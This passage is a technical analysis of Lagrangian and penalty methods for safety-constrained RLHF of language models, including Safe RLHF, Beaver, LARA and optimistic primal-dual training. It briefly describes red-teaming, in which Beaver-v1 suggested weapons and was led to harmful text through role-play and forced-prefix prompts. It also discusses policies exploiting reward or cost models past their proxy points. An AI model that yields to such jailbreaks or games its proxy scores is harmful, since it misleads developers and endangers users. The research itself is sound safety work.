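The stated goal of Safe RLHF is the highest expected reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a limit on the average cost over prompts and answers:

average of C ≤ d

The following invented sets of ten answers all meet a budget of 0.

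| Costs of the ten answers | Average cost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nine at −1, one at 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at −6, five at 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Two at −12, eight at 3 | 0 | 8 |

Only the first set meets the original goal. In the others, very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) raises the same objection, that a limit on expected cost cannot guarantee every response is safe. Averages also hid violations in the robot tasks, but costs there could not be negative, so a budget of 0 ruled out all unsafe contact.

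Averaging log-odds makes the problem worse. An answer with a cost of −6 has about a 0.25 percent chance of being harmful, so lowering its cost to −12 reduces that chance by at most 0.25 percentage points. But it also lets another answer's cost rise from −3 to 3 without changing the average, which raises that answer's chance of being harmful from 5 to 95 percent.

Reinforcement learning also penalizes an answer no more for crossing the line from safe to harmful than for any other cost increase of the same size. Raising an answer's cost from −0.1 to 0.1, which crosses that line, lowers the objective by exactly as much as raising it from −3.1 to −2.9, which does not. At λ = 1, a reward gain of 0.2 offsets either increase, and with a gain that small, annotators would prefer the new answer only 55 percent of the time.

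In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues lowered the budget to −3, which leaves less room for offsetting but doesn't eliminate it. If no answer can score below −M, a budget of −3 guarantees only that the share of harmful answers is below 1 − 3/M, which is half for M = 6 and three quarters for M = 12. In those two rounds, they also added a small penalty on large cost scores when training the cost model. They meant this to make the cost model more stable and general, but it should also limit how much a single very safe answer can offset.

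The mix of training prompts also affects how much harm a budget allows. Suppose the budget is 0 and everyday questions always produce answers with a cost of −4. The answers to the other prompts can then have an average cost of 4 if everyday questions make up half of the prompts, but only 1 if they make up a fifth. Dai and colleagues changed the mix in every round, so the same budget could allow different amounts of harm.

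### Why the published update can blow up

Safe RLHF changes the logarithm of the multiplier instead of the multiplier itself. With g for the overspend, meaning a moving average of the cost minus the budget, the update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλg

Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ positive. The factor λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of λg with respect to ln λ is λg.

The paper does not examine how this rule behaves over time, so the analysis that follows is additional to it. For small steps, the update approximates the differential equation

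dλ/dt = αλ²g

Dividing both sides by λ² and integrating gives

1/λ = 1/λ₀ − α × (accumulated overspend)

This rule subtracts the accumulated constraint violation from 1/λ instead of adding it to λ, so λ becomes infinite when 1/λ reaches zero. The table compares the two rules in continuous time, starting from λ = 1 with α = 0.01.

| Updates | Steady violation of 1: ordinary λ | Steady violation of 1: Safe RLHF λ | Steady margin of 1: ordinary λ | Steady margin of 1: Safe RLHF λ |
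|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 1.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2 | Infinite | 0 | 0.5 |

With separate updates, λ is about 52 after 100 updates and above 1,000 after 103. Soon afterwards it exceeds the largest number a computer can store in the usual format.

An ordinary multiplier grows without bound only if the accumulated constraint violation does. Under the Safe RLHF rule, the multiplier diverges once the accumulated violation reaches the finite value 1/(αλ₀). It can therefore diverge even when the constraint is feasible, if the model takes too long to satisfy it.

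At low values, the rule instead raises λ too slowly. Suppose a long safe period has reduced λ to 0.1 and the model then starts to exceed its budget by 1. With α = 0.01, an ordinary multiplier returns to 1 in 90 updates. The Safe RLHF multiplier takes 900, then becomes infinite after another 100.

A large λ can also collapse in a single update. If λ has reached 1,000 and the average cost then falls to 1 below the budget, the next update multiplies λ by e^−10, reducing it to about 0.045. If the average cost then stays 1 above the budget, λ takes about 2,100 updates to climb back to 1, so a blow-up can lead to a long period with almost no penalty for harm.

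### What a cap of 5 does

A public training script by PKU-Alignment, the research group that released the Safe RLHF code, caps λ at 5. It starts λ at 1, with a budget of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in Beaver's first round. The script includes no explanation for the cap, but judging from the calculation above, it may be there to prevent runaway growth. With a steady violation of 1 and no cap, λ would pass 5 at the ninth update, reach about 330 at the twelfth and about 10¹⁷ at the thirteenth.

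The cap also prevents the sudden collapse of λ. If λ is 5 and the average cost is 1 below the budget, one update reduces λ only to about 3.

The cap also limits how much priority safety can have. Because of the division by 1 + λ, reward always keeps at least one sixth of the weight. As with the game agent, training enforces the budget only if the optimal multiplier λ* is below the cap. Otherwise, training trades safety off against reward.

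The bound based on slack suggests when a cap of 5 is high enough. Suppose a model that refuses everything has an average cost of −6 and an average reward 20 below that of the best model within the budget. With a budget of 0, its slack is 6, so λ* is at most 20/6, or about 3.3, and the cap does no harm. With a budget of −3, its slack is only 3. If the reward gap is still 20, the bound rises to about 6.7, and a cap of 5 may be too low.

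At the cap, a plainly harmful answer rarely scores better overall than a refusal. If its cost is 6 higher, its reward must be 30 higher to compensate, and a lead of only 5 means that annotators would find it more helpful 99.3 percent of the time. But a borderline answer with a cost 0.2 higher than a safe alternative needs a reward lead of only 1, which corresponds to a preference of 73 percent.

### Three rounds of training

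The settings Dai and colleagues published for the Beaver models do not include a cap. The last row of the table gives 1/(αλ₀) for those settings.

| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca's data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Accumulated overspend that makes λ infinite | 100 | 50 | 25 |

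The later rounds were therefore at greater risk of λ blowing up. If the average cost had started the second round at 0 and stayed there, it would have exceeded the limit by 3 at each update, and λ would have become infinite after about 17 updates.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Most of the prompts in the set invited harm, so neither figure describes everyday use. Dai and colleagues also had people compare the models' answers in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 rated 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, people would prefer its answer about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

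These gains did not come from the multiplier alone. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Beaver-v1, for example, refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then suggested knives and guns. It also produced harmful text when asked to play a role or to begin its answer with a set phrase. In the paper's examples, Beaver-v3 refused such requests. The evaluation set included 10 percent of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so it partly tested the kinds of attack that the new data covered.

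Each round also used newly labelled answers, new reward and cost models, and a new reference model. The KL penalty discouraged Beaver-v2 from moving away from Beaver-v1, which had already moved away from Alpaca, so the model could change more over three rounds than in one. A fair test of the multiplier would compare it with a model trained with a fixed weight on the same three rounds of data.

The third round does fit threshold priority better than strict priority. According to Dai and colleagues, the model was by then safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness, while the reward scores of its answers rose.

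### The comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest improved safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the learned multiplier did better than either.

This is evidence that a learned multiplier can spare us a search for a good fixed weight, but not that it beats a well-chosen one. The KL penalty gives each value of λ a single best policy, so a fixed weight equal to λ* has the same optimum as the constrained problem. Any advantage of the learned multiplier must therefore come from the path training takes or from gaps between the seven weights. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 weights for each robot task and still found some budgets hard to hit.

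The KL penalty may also have put the high fixed weights at a disadvantage. Their objective in the paper is R − νC, where ν is the fixed weight, with no division by 1 + ν. If those runs used the usual KL penalty of 0.1, its strength relative to the whole objective was about 0.001 at ν = 100, compared with 0.05 for the learned multiplier. The model could then have drifted much further from its reference and lost helpfulness.

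GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged the comparison. Under its instructions for rating harmlessness, a model whose answer was already safe should also try to offer more helpful information. A model that simply refused could therefore lose points for harmlessness because it was unhelpful. This would put models trained with the highest fixed weights at a disadvantage, since they are the most likely to refuse in this way.

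### Safe RLHF-V and a bounded multiplier

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. They found that plain multiplier updates could make such a model collapse, so they restricted λ to a fixed range:

λ ← min(ν_max, max(0, λ + αg))

where ν_max is the upper limit. This is the ordinary update with a cap. The paper's appendix still gives the logarithmic rule without a cap, but the training curves fit the bounded rule better. λ eventually fell to zero, whereas a multiplier under the logarithmic rule can only approach zero.

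At the start of training, the model's cost was above its threshold, and λ quickly rose to its upper limit. λ stayed there while harmful answers became less common, then oscillated with the cost near the threshold, and finally fell to zero. While λ was at its limit, a large enough gain in reward could still outweigh the penalty for harmful answers. Ji and colleagues do not give the value of ν_max, which sets that limit, so it is impossible to judge how large the gain would have to be. The fall to zero means that by the end the model was staying within the threshold without a penalty.

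Learning the multiplier λ made training much less sensitive to its initial value. In tests with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, fixing λ far too high or too low caused collapse, illogical answers or gibberish. When λ was learned, the final model beat the original in about 70 percent of comparisons for both helpfulness and safety, whatever λ's starting value.

Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, another such model, show how keeping harm within a budget differs from minimizing it. On the team's own test set, GPT-4o judged the constrained model safer than the original in 57.9 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 77.0 percent. A model trained with PPO on safety alone won 95.7 percent of its safety comparisons. The constrained model could have become much safer, but its objective did not reward lowering the cost further once it was within the budget.

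The quality of the cost model again limits what λ can enforce. With 5,000 training pairs, the version for images and text ranked only 54.5 percent of test pairs correctly, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, it ranked 80.4 percent correctly and gave 89.7 percent of answers a cost with the correct sign. The reward model reached 82.2 percent with only 5,000 pairs. In a project with little labelled data, the multiplier might therefore enforce a limit on a cost that measures harm poorly.

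### A bounded multiplier in 2026

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* treats the bounded multiplier as a weight that an adversary sets to the worst value within a fixed range. The paper tests the approach on the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70m, using reward and cost models from the Beaver project that are about a hundred times larger.

For each batch of answers, the algorithm updates λ ten times with a step size of 0.5 before it updates the language model. All ten steps use the same constraint violation because the answers don't change between them, so a violation of 0.2 raises λ by 1 unless λ reaches its upper limit first. λ therefore changes much faster than the proofs by Borkar and by Tessler and colleagues allow.

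The paper's convergence theorem does not cover this experiment because the theorem requires an objective that curves downward in the multiplier λ, and the Lagrangian is linear in λ. The worst λ can therefore jump between zero and the upper limit as the policy changes. Making λ decay would add the required curvature but allow the policy to violate the constraint slightly.

In the experiment, the combined objective, averaged over five random seeds, fell during training and then levelled off. This is encouraging but does not show that the model met the safety constraint, because the curve could look similar if λ were stuck at its upper limit while the model still violated the constraint.

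### Evidence on use by developers

The PPO implementation in PaddleNLP, an open-source library for language models, draws on the Safe RLHF code, according to the library's *RLHF* documentation. The features the documentation mentions, such as reward normalization and a pretraining loss, help stabilize PPO and do not require a Lagrange multiplier.

In their review of earlier work, Dai and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had used red-teaming prompts in RLHF to reduce harm. They cited Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example of an approach in which developers must adjust the weights on different objectives by hand. Neither practice involves a learned multiplier, and reusing PPO code does not show that a company has trained a commercial assistant with one.

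## Language models whose multiplier is solved for in advance or updated by prediction

Beaver's training had to search for the multiplier's value while the language model was still changing. The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its reference, makes much of that search unnecessary because it gives an exact formula for the best policy at each λ. A developer can use this formula to predict the harm at any λ from responses the reference model has already given, and so find the optimal multiplier λ* before training starts.

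### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Let r and c be the reward and cost of a response y to a prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference model. With a KL penalty of strength β and a budget d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = average of (r − λc) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + λd

For each prompt, consider the policy

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/β) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z_λ. After substituting this into the Lagrangian, each prompt contributes

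β ln Z_λ(x) − β KL(π‖π_λ)

apart from the constant λd. The KL term is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the best policy. The largest value of the Lagrangian at λ is therefore

D(λ) = β × (average over prompts of ln Z_λ(x)) + λd

The optimal multiplier minimizes D over λ ≥ 0. A search over billions of network parameters has become a search over one number.

The slope and curvature of D have simple meanings:

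D′(λ) = d − (expected cost under π_λ)

D″(λ) = (average over prompts of the variance of c under π_λ) / β

A variance can't be negative, so D is convex and expected cost never rises as λ rises. If the budget binds, a binary search can find the λ at which expected cost equals the budget. The variance is within prompts because a higher λ only moves probability between responses to the same prompt. A prompt whose responses all have the same cost adds nothing to D's curvature, however harmful they are.

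### A weak KL penalty and an unstable multiplier

Suppose a developer fully re-optimizes the policy after every multiplier update. The ordinary rule then changes λ by −αD′(λ), which is gradient descent on D. Near λ*, each update multiplies the error in λ by

1 − α Var(c)/β

where Var(c) is the average variance within prompts. The error shrinks only if α is below 2β/Var(c), so weakening the KL penalty lowers the largest stable step size.

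In the two-answer problem, only the harmful answer has any reward or cost, both equal to 1. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the formula gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/β))

for the probability of a harmful answer. With a budget of 0.2, the variance at λ* is 0.16, so α must be below 1.25 for β = 0.1 and below 0.125 for β = 0.01. With no KL penalty the limit is zero, which is why the fully re-optimized model kept jumping between the two answers at every step size.

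Solving for λ gives λ* = 1 + β ln((1 − d)/d) for budgets up to one half:

| Harmful answers allowed | λ* for β = 0.1 | λ* for β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14 | 1.014 |
| 1% | 1.46 | 1.046 |
| One in a million | 2.38 | 1.138 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

The stability limit applies only near λ*. At a budget of 1 percent and β = 0.1, it allows an α of up to about 20. But with α = 10, if λ starts at 1, it jumps to 5.9 at the first update and then falls by at most 0.1 per update, so it takes about 45 updates to come back down.

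The last row of the table is infinite because the formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, which can shrink it but never make it zero. Without the KL penalty, any λ above 1 would eliminate the harmful answer. The KL penalty therefore prevents any finite multiplier from giving safety strict priority in this example.

With a budget of zero, every update raises λ, as happened with the game agent. But here the overspend shrinks as λ rises. Once λ is well above 1, p is about exp(−(λ − 1)/β), and the update rule gives

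λ ≈ 1 + β ln(αt/β)

after t updates. With α = β = 0.1, the share of harmful answers is then about 1/t. λ reaches 1.69 after a thousand updates and 2.38 after a million, so each tenfold increase in training adds only 0.23, whereas the game agent's multiplier grew in proportion to the number of updates.

### Calculating λ before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculate λ* first and then train the language model once. They collect responses from the reference model, score them for reward and safety, and minimize D by reweighting them. The same scored responses can be reused for any β or budget. The trained model's average safety score must exceed the reference model's by at least b, which is equivalent to setting a budget that is b below the reference model's average cost.

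Once λ* is known, the final stage is ordinary preference training on the fixed score r − λ*c. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. For each pair, the algorithm picks a winner at random, with a probability that depends on the difference between the two scores. With enough pairs and a flexible enough model, the trained model approaches π_λ*.

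Huang and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, as Beaver did, and used the reward and cost models of Beaver-v1. They predicted safety from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, trained models at eight values of λ and measured the models' safety. The table shows six of the eight values.

| λ | Predicted safety improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
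| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval, and the other two slightly underestimated the improvement. At λ = 0.1 the model became less safe than Alpaca, because training for reward pushed it toward harmful answers and the penalty was too weak to stop this. In the table, the predicted improvement rises by about 6.5 per unit of λ between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, so a learned multiplier with full re-optimization would need a step size below about 2/6.5 ≈ 0.31.

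GPT-4 Turbo also compared the answers. At any given level of helpfulness, the new method was the safest of the methods tested, which included Beaver-v1. Training took about 15 hours per model on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

A second version of the method needs no reward or cost model. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then scores each response by how much training raised or lowered its probability under each model. This version did slightly worse than the first. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to these scores, which predicted human preferences less accurately than the reward and cost models did.

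Their theory contains a mistake that affects the choice of step size. It bounds the curvature of D by G/β, where G is the largest possible safety score, but the variance of the scores can reach G², so the curvature can reach G²/β. If half the scores are 10, half are −10, and β = 0.1, the suggested step of β/G is 0.01, five times the stability limit of 0.002.

Reweighting also can't use a response that the reference model never gave. If a safe answer to some prompt appears once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 128 misses it 88 percent of the time. λ must then be higher to meet the budget with the sampled answers. Huang and colleagues found this bias when they collected fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits, but about 600 prompts were enough.

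### Wrong scores and new prompts

The safety measurements in the table came from the same cost model that guided training. They show that the calculation of λ works, but they can't show whether the cost model recognizes harm. Huang and colleagues therefore also bound the damage from inaccurate scores. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the difference between the safety scores of two responses to the same prompt, measured on responses from the reference model. The true safety margin then falls short of the target by at most

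(ε/√2) × (1 + √(average of (π/π_ref)²))

where π is the trained model and the average is over the reference model's responses. Errors that shift all responses to a prompt equally cancel out, because the limit is relative to the reference model.

The bound grows as the trained model moves away from its reference. If training concentrates on a response that the reference model gives 1 percent of the time, the shortfall can be up to 7.8ε, and if the reference model gives it once in 10,000 times, up to 71ε. These are worst cases, but the danger is real because training favours the responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. A similar bound limits the loss of reward when the reward model is wrong.

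A learned multiplier would rely on the same faulty scores, but it would be updated using scores for the model in training, so it can rise if that model turns out less safe than the formula predicts. A multiplier calculated in advance can't make this correction or adapt to new prompts. In the two-answer problem with β = 0.1, λ = 1.46 holds harm at 1 percent. If people start asking questions for which the harmful answer is worth 1.5, a model that follows the formula with the same λ gives that answer 60 percent of the time. Holding harm at 1 percent would take a λ of 1.96. A λ calculated in advance therefore gives safety threshold priority only on prompts like those in the calculation, and acts only as an exchange rate on others.

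### Choosing among responses without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation without changing the language model. Its method, LARA, has the model write 20 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc (best-of-N selection with N = 20). To adapt to new prompts, a developer only has to recalculate λ.

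The team calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They tested LARA mainly on two models with about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For Llama, they also varied the budget:

| Budget | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

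Even an infinite λ can only select the safest of the 20 responses, so the average cost has a minimum. λ rises steeply as the budget approaches this minimum, and lowering the average cost by the last 0.14 takes ten times the penalty. At λ = 17.37, a response whose cost is 0.1 higher than another's must have a reward more than 1.7 higher to be selected over it, so safety has close to strict priority among the 20 responses.

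Best-of-N does not exactly match the constrained problem, although Chittepu and colleagues present it that way. The formula spreads probability over many responses, while best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the two-answer problem with β = 0.1, a budget of 1 percent gives λ = 1.46, and best-of-20 returns a harmful answer only when all 20 samples are harmful, about once in a million prompts. With a budget of 60 percent, λ is 0.96, and best-of-20 returns a harmful answer almost every time. In the Llama experiment, the average cost stayed within 0.15 of every binding budget and never exceeded it. The mismatch may be smaller there because different prompts switch from one response to another at different values of λ.

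The paper also proves a bound on the error from calibrating with a limited sample, but the bound is far too loose to use. With 20 responses per prompt, scores between −1 and 1, λ up to 2 and β = 0.1, one of its terms is about 10⁵¹. The measured costs are much better evidence that the calibration works.

To guard against differences between the calibration prompts and real use, the team recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of those prompts, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range. Resampling shows how much λ varies by chance, but not how new kinds of prompts would change it. It also can't correct errors in the cost model, which affect every resample.

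When scoring models from the Beaver project rated the answers, LARA with best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. GPT-4o-mini gave LARA's answers nearly the same ratings whether λ was zero, calibrated or far too high. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the team trained its own reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset from the same project as the scoring models. The two sets of models may therefore share errors that GPT-4o-mini does not make.

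LARA can also steer a model by using r − λc to adjust the probability of each next token. Here λ is only a heuristic, because the correct adjustment depends on every way the response might continue. Most methods of this kind gave less helpful answers than the unsteered model.

### Updates that look one step ahead

Training can also keep learning λ but respond to where the cost is heading. If g_t is the overspend at update t, an optimistic update of the multiplier is

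λ ← max(0, λ + α(2g_t − g_{t−1}))

The expression 2g_t − g_{t−1} is what the next overspend would be if it changed by the same amount again. If overspend has just fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the rule uses 0.1 instead of 0.2, so λ rises more slowly as the policy approaches its budget.

In the two-answer problem without a KL penalty, ordinary simultaneous updates make p and λ spiral away from the solution. If both use optimistic updates with a step size of 0.1, they spiral inward instead, and their distance from the solution shrinks by about 27 percent with each turn around it.

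Adding up the optimistic updates shows how they relate to the controllers in Safety Gym. As long as λ stays above zero,

λ_T = λ₀ + α × (sum of g_t) + α(g_T − g₀)

The last term responds to the current constraint violation, so the multiplier behaves like a controller with equal proportional and integral gains. The designer has one fewer setting to tune, but can't increase the damping without also making the integral term faster.

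Researchers used optimistic updates in constrained reinforcement learning before they applied them to language models. ReLOAD, by Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, used them in 2023, and in the same year Ding, Wei and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for an optimistic method in constrained decision processes.

### A last-iterate theorem for preference training

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, extend this approach to language models with a KL penalty. Their algorithm keeps a current policy and multiplier, plus a prediction of each. Every round has four steps:

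1. Predict the next policy, starting from the current policy and using the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier, starting from the current multiplier and using the cost of the previous predicted policy.
3. Update the current policy using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the current multiplier using the cost of the new predicted policy.

In the neural network version, both policy steps start from the same parameters, so the algorithm can calculate the reward and cost gradients once and combine them with two values of λ.

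The theorem covers training that can choose any response probabilities directly. After t rounds,

KL(π*‖π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ Kρ^(t−1)

where K is a constant and ρ is below 1. The error bound on the last policy and multiplier thus shrinks by a fixed factor every round, with no averaging. The theorem assumes that some policy has slack in every constraint, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, p_min.

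For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each policy update and on p_min. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so p_min must be below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The neighbourhood may therefore be too large for the bound to be informative about a real model.

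The paper's small test is almost the two-answer problem, with a harm limit of 30 percent, a reference model already at 30 percent, β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones converged. The ordinary method failed because its steps were too large. If both variables update from their old values, small disturbances around the solution die out when the multiplier's step size is below β/(p(1 − p)), or about 0.24, which is half the limit for a fully re-optimized policy. The test shows that optimistic updates can converge with larger steps, which is useful when nobody knows the step-size limit in advance.

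The language model experiment used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1. Li and colleagues chose a multiplier step size of 0.5, more than ten times Beaver's, to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. The optimistic version's final answers also received higher ratings from the scoring models for both helpfulness and safety.

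Unlike the theorem, this experiment used an optimistic update only for the multiplier and trained the policy with standard PPO. It also updated ln λ, as in Safe RLHF, instead of λ. In the two-answer problem, optimism in the multiplier alone damps the cycle if p updates before λ, but if they update simultaneously, it only cancels the outward drift. The experiment is good evidence that an optimistic multiplier withstands a large step size. A comparison with ordinary training at a well-chosen step size, or with a PID controller, would show whether it has any other advantage.

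### Limits on scores that stop being reliable

Constraints can also protect training from errors in the reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined two automatic measures, one comparing the wording of each reply with that of a human reply and the other checking whether both had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for human judgement.

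As training raised either reward, the quality score first rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful proxy for quality. The two rewards were correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately. A fixed weighting can't stop each reward at its own point, so the team turned the points into constraints with learned multipliers. They compared four versions:

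| Method | Training maximizes | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Nothing | Each reward equals its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each reward reaches at least its proxy point |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the rewards | No reward exceeds its proxy point, and the model stays close to the original |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each reward equals its proxy point |

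With μ-PPO, a multiplier can fall to zero once its reward reaches the target, but that reward may keep rising as the model improves on the other reward. An equality constraint prevents this because its multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constrained approach improved the quality score. They also developed a version that searches for the proxy points in a single training run instead of several. The convergence guarantee they cite covers only the average of all policies during training.

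In μ-PPO with a single reward r and multiplier μ, the formula for π_λ gives a best policy proportional to π_ref × exp(μr). The multiplier therefore acts as 1/β, and learning it amounts to choosing the strength of the KL penalty automatically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes this single-reward case among its comparison methods, with a language model supplying the reward. The standard PPO training in the GPT-2 experiments also had a multiplier of this kind, since it raised the KL penalty when the model moved too far from the original and lowered it otherwise.

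A cost model is a proxy too, so beyond some point a lower cost score may no longer mean less harm. Under threshold priority, training stops pushing the score down once the model is within budget, and a developer can set the budget so that this happens before that point. Strict priority keeps pushing the score as low as possible, even if the last part of the reduction comes from responses that the cost model scores as less harmful than they are.

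## Fixed one-sided penalties in place of a learned multiplier

Threshold priority attaches no penalty to cost within the budget. A fixed λ doesn't work that way, because it charges for every unit of cost, including those the budget allows. A designer can instead charge only for the excess, by training the policy to maximize

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

where the weight κ is fixed. Capping a learned multiplier at κ leads to the same objective, as the game agent's case showed, but here the algorithm has no multiplier to learn.

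### One best policy in the two-answer problem

In the two-answer problem, p is the probability of a harmful answer and the budget is 0.2, so the objective becomes

p − κ max(0, p − 0.2)

The score rises with p at a rate of 1 up to the budget and changes at a rate of 1 − κ beyond it. If κ is above 1, the second rate is negative, so the score has a single peak at p = 0.2. No fixed linear weight produces this peak, because the right policy could at best tie with all the others.

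κ can also be far too high without changing the best policy. For the delivery robot, any κ above 5 selects the three-to-one mixture of the middle and short routes, which delivers 85 parcels. An ordinary fixed weight of 10 would select the middle route on every shift, with 80 parcels, and a weight of 1,000 would select the long route, with 40.

The penalty needs a sharp corner at the budget to hold p there with a finite weight. A quadratic penalty, (κ/2) max(0, p − 0.2)², has zero slope at the budget, so the policy always gains by exceeding it slightly, and p settles at 0.2 + 1/κ. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as their weight goes to infinity. An augmented Lagrangian, such as the one Lu and colleagues use, removes the excess by combining the quadratic penalty with a learned multiplier.

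### Chatter around the budget

The corner makes gradient steps jump back and forth. With step size η, each update raises p by η while p is within the budget and lowers it by η(κ − 1) while p is over. Neither step shrinks as p nears 0.2, so p chatters within a band of width ηκ. For η = 0.01:

| κ | Step up | Step down | Band for p | Share of updates over budget | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
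| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.195 to 0.21 | 67% | about 0.2025 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 50% | about 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.21 | 20% | about 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.21 | 5% | about 0.11 |

The penalty has weight κ on one update in every κ and weight 0 on the rest, so its average weight is 1, the optimal multiplier. With a high κ, the policy rarely exceeds its budget, but it loses reward. At κ = 20, the model gets little more than half the reward the budget allows, although the best policy under the penalty is still p = 0.2. Smaller steps shrink the chatter in proportion, but they did not shrink the learned multiplier's circle in the same way, because the circle's size depended on where the run started.

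In practice, the algorithm has only a noisy estimate of the cost. Suppose the estimates are normally distributed around the true cost with standard deviation σ. The average weight on cost is then κ times the probability that the estimate is over budget, and the policy settles where this average equals λ*. It settles about 1.6σ below the budget if κ is 20 times λ*, at the budget if κ is twice λ*, and about 1.3σ above it if κ is only 1.1 times λ*. Noise softens the penalty's corner, but a high κ still makes the policy cautious, and a κ barely above λ* lets it exceed the budget.

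This calculation assumes that the errors in the estimated cost are independent of those in its gradient. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that penalties generally require separate estimates of the two, and that the mismatch between them causes bias. Earlier researchers dealt with this bias by collecting extra samples, averaging over many updates, or studying only noiseless constraints.

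### Why a finite weight is enough

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced P3O, an algorithm that trains robots with a one-sided penalty. It relies on the exact-penalty theorem, under which the best policy within the budget also maximizes the penalized objective if the penalty coefficient κ is at least the optimal multiplier λ*.

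The proof takes a few lines. Let π* and λ* form a saddle point of the Lagrangian. For any policy π,

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

≤ J_R(π) − λ* max(0, J_C(π) − d)

≤ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d)

≤ J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d)

= J_R(π*)

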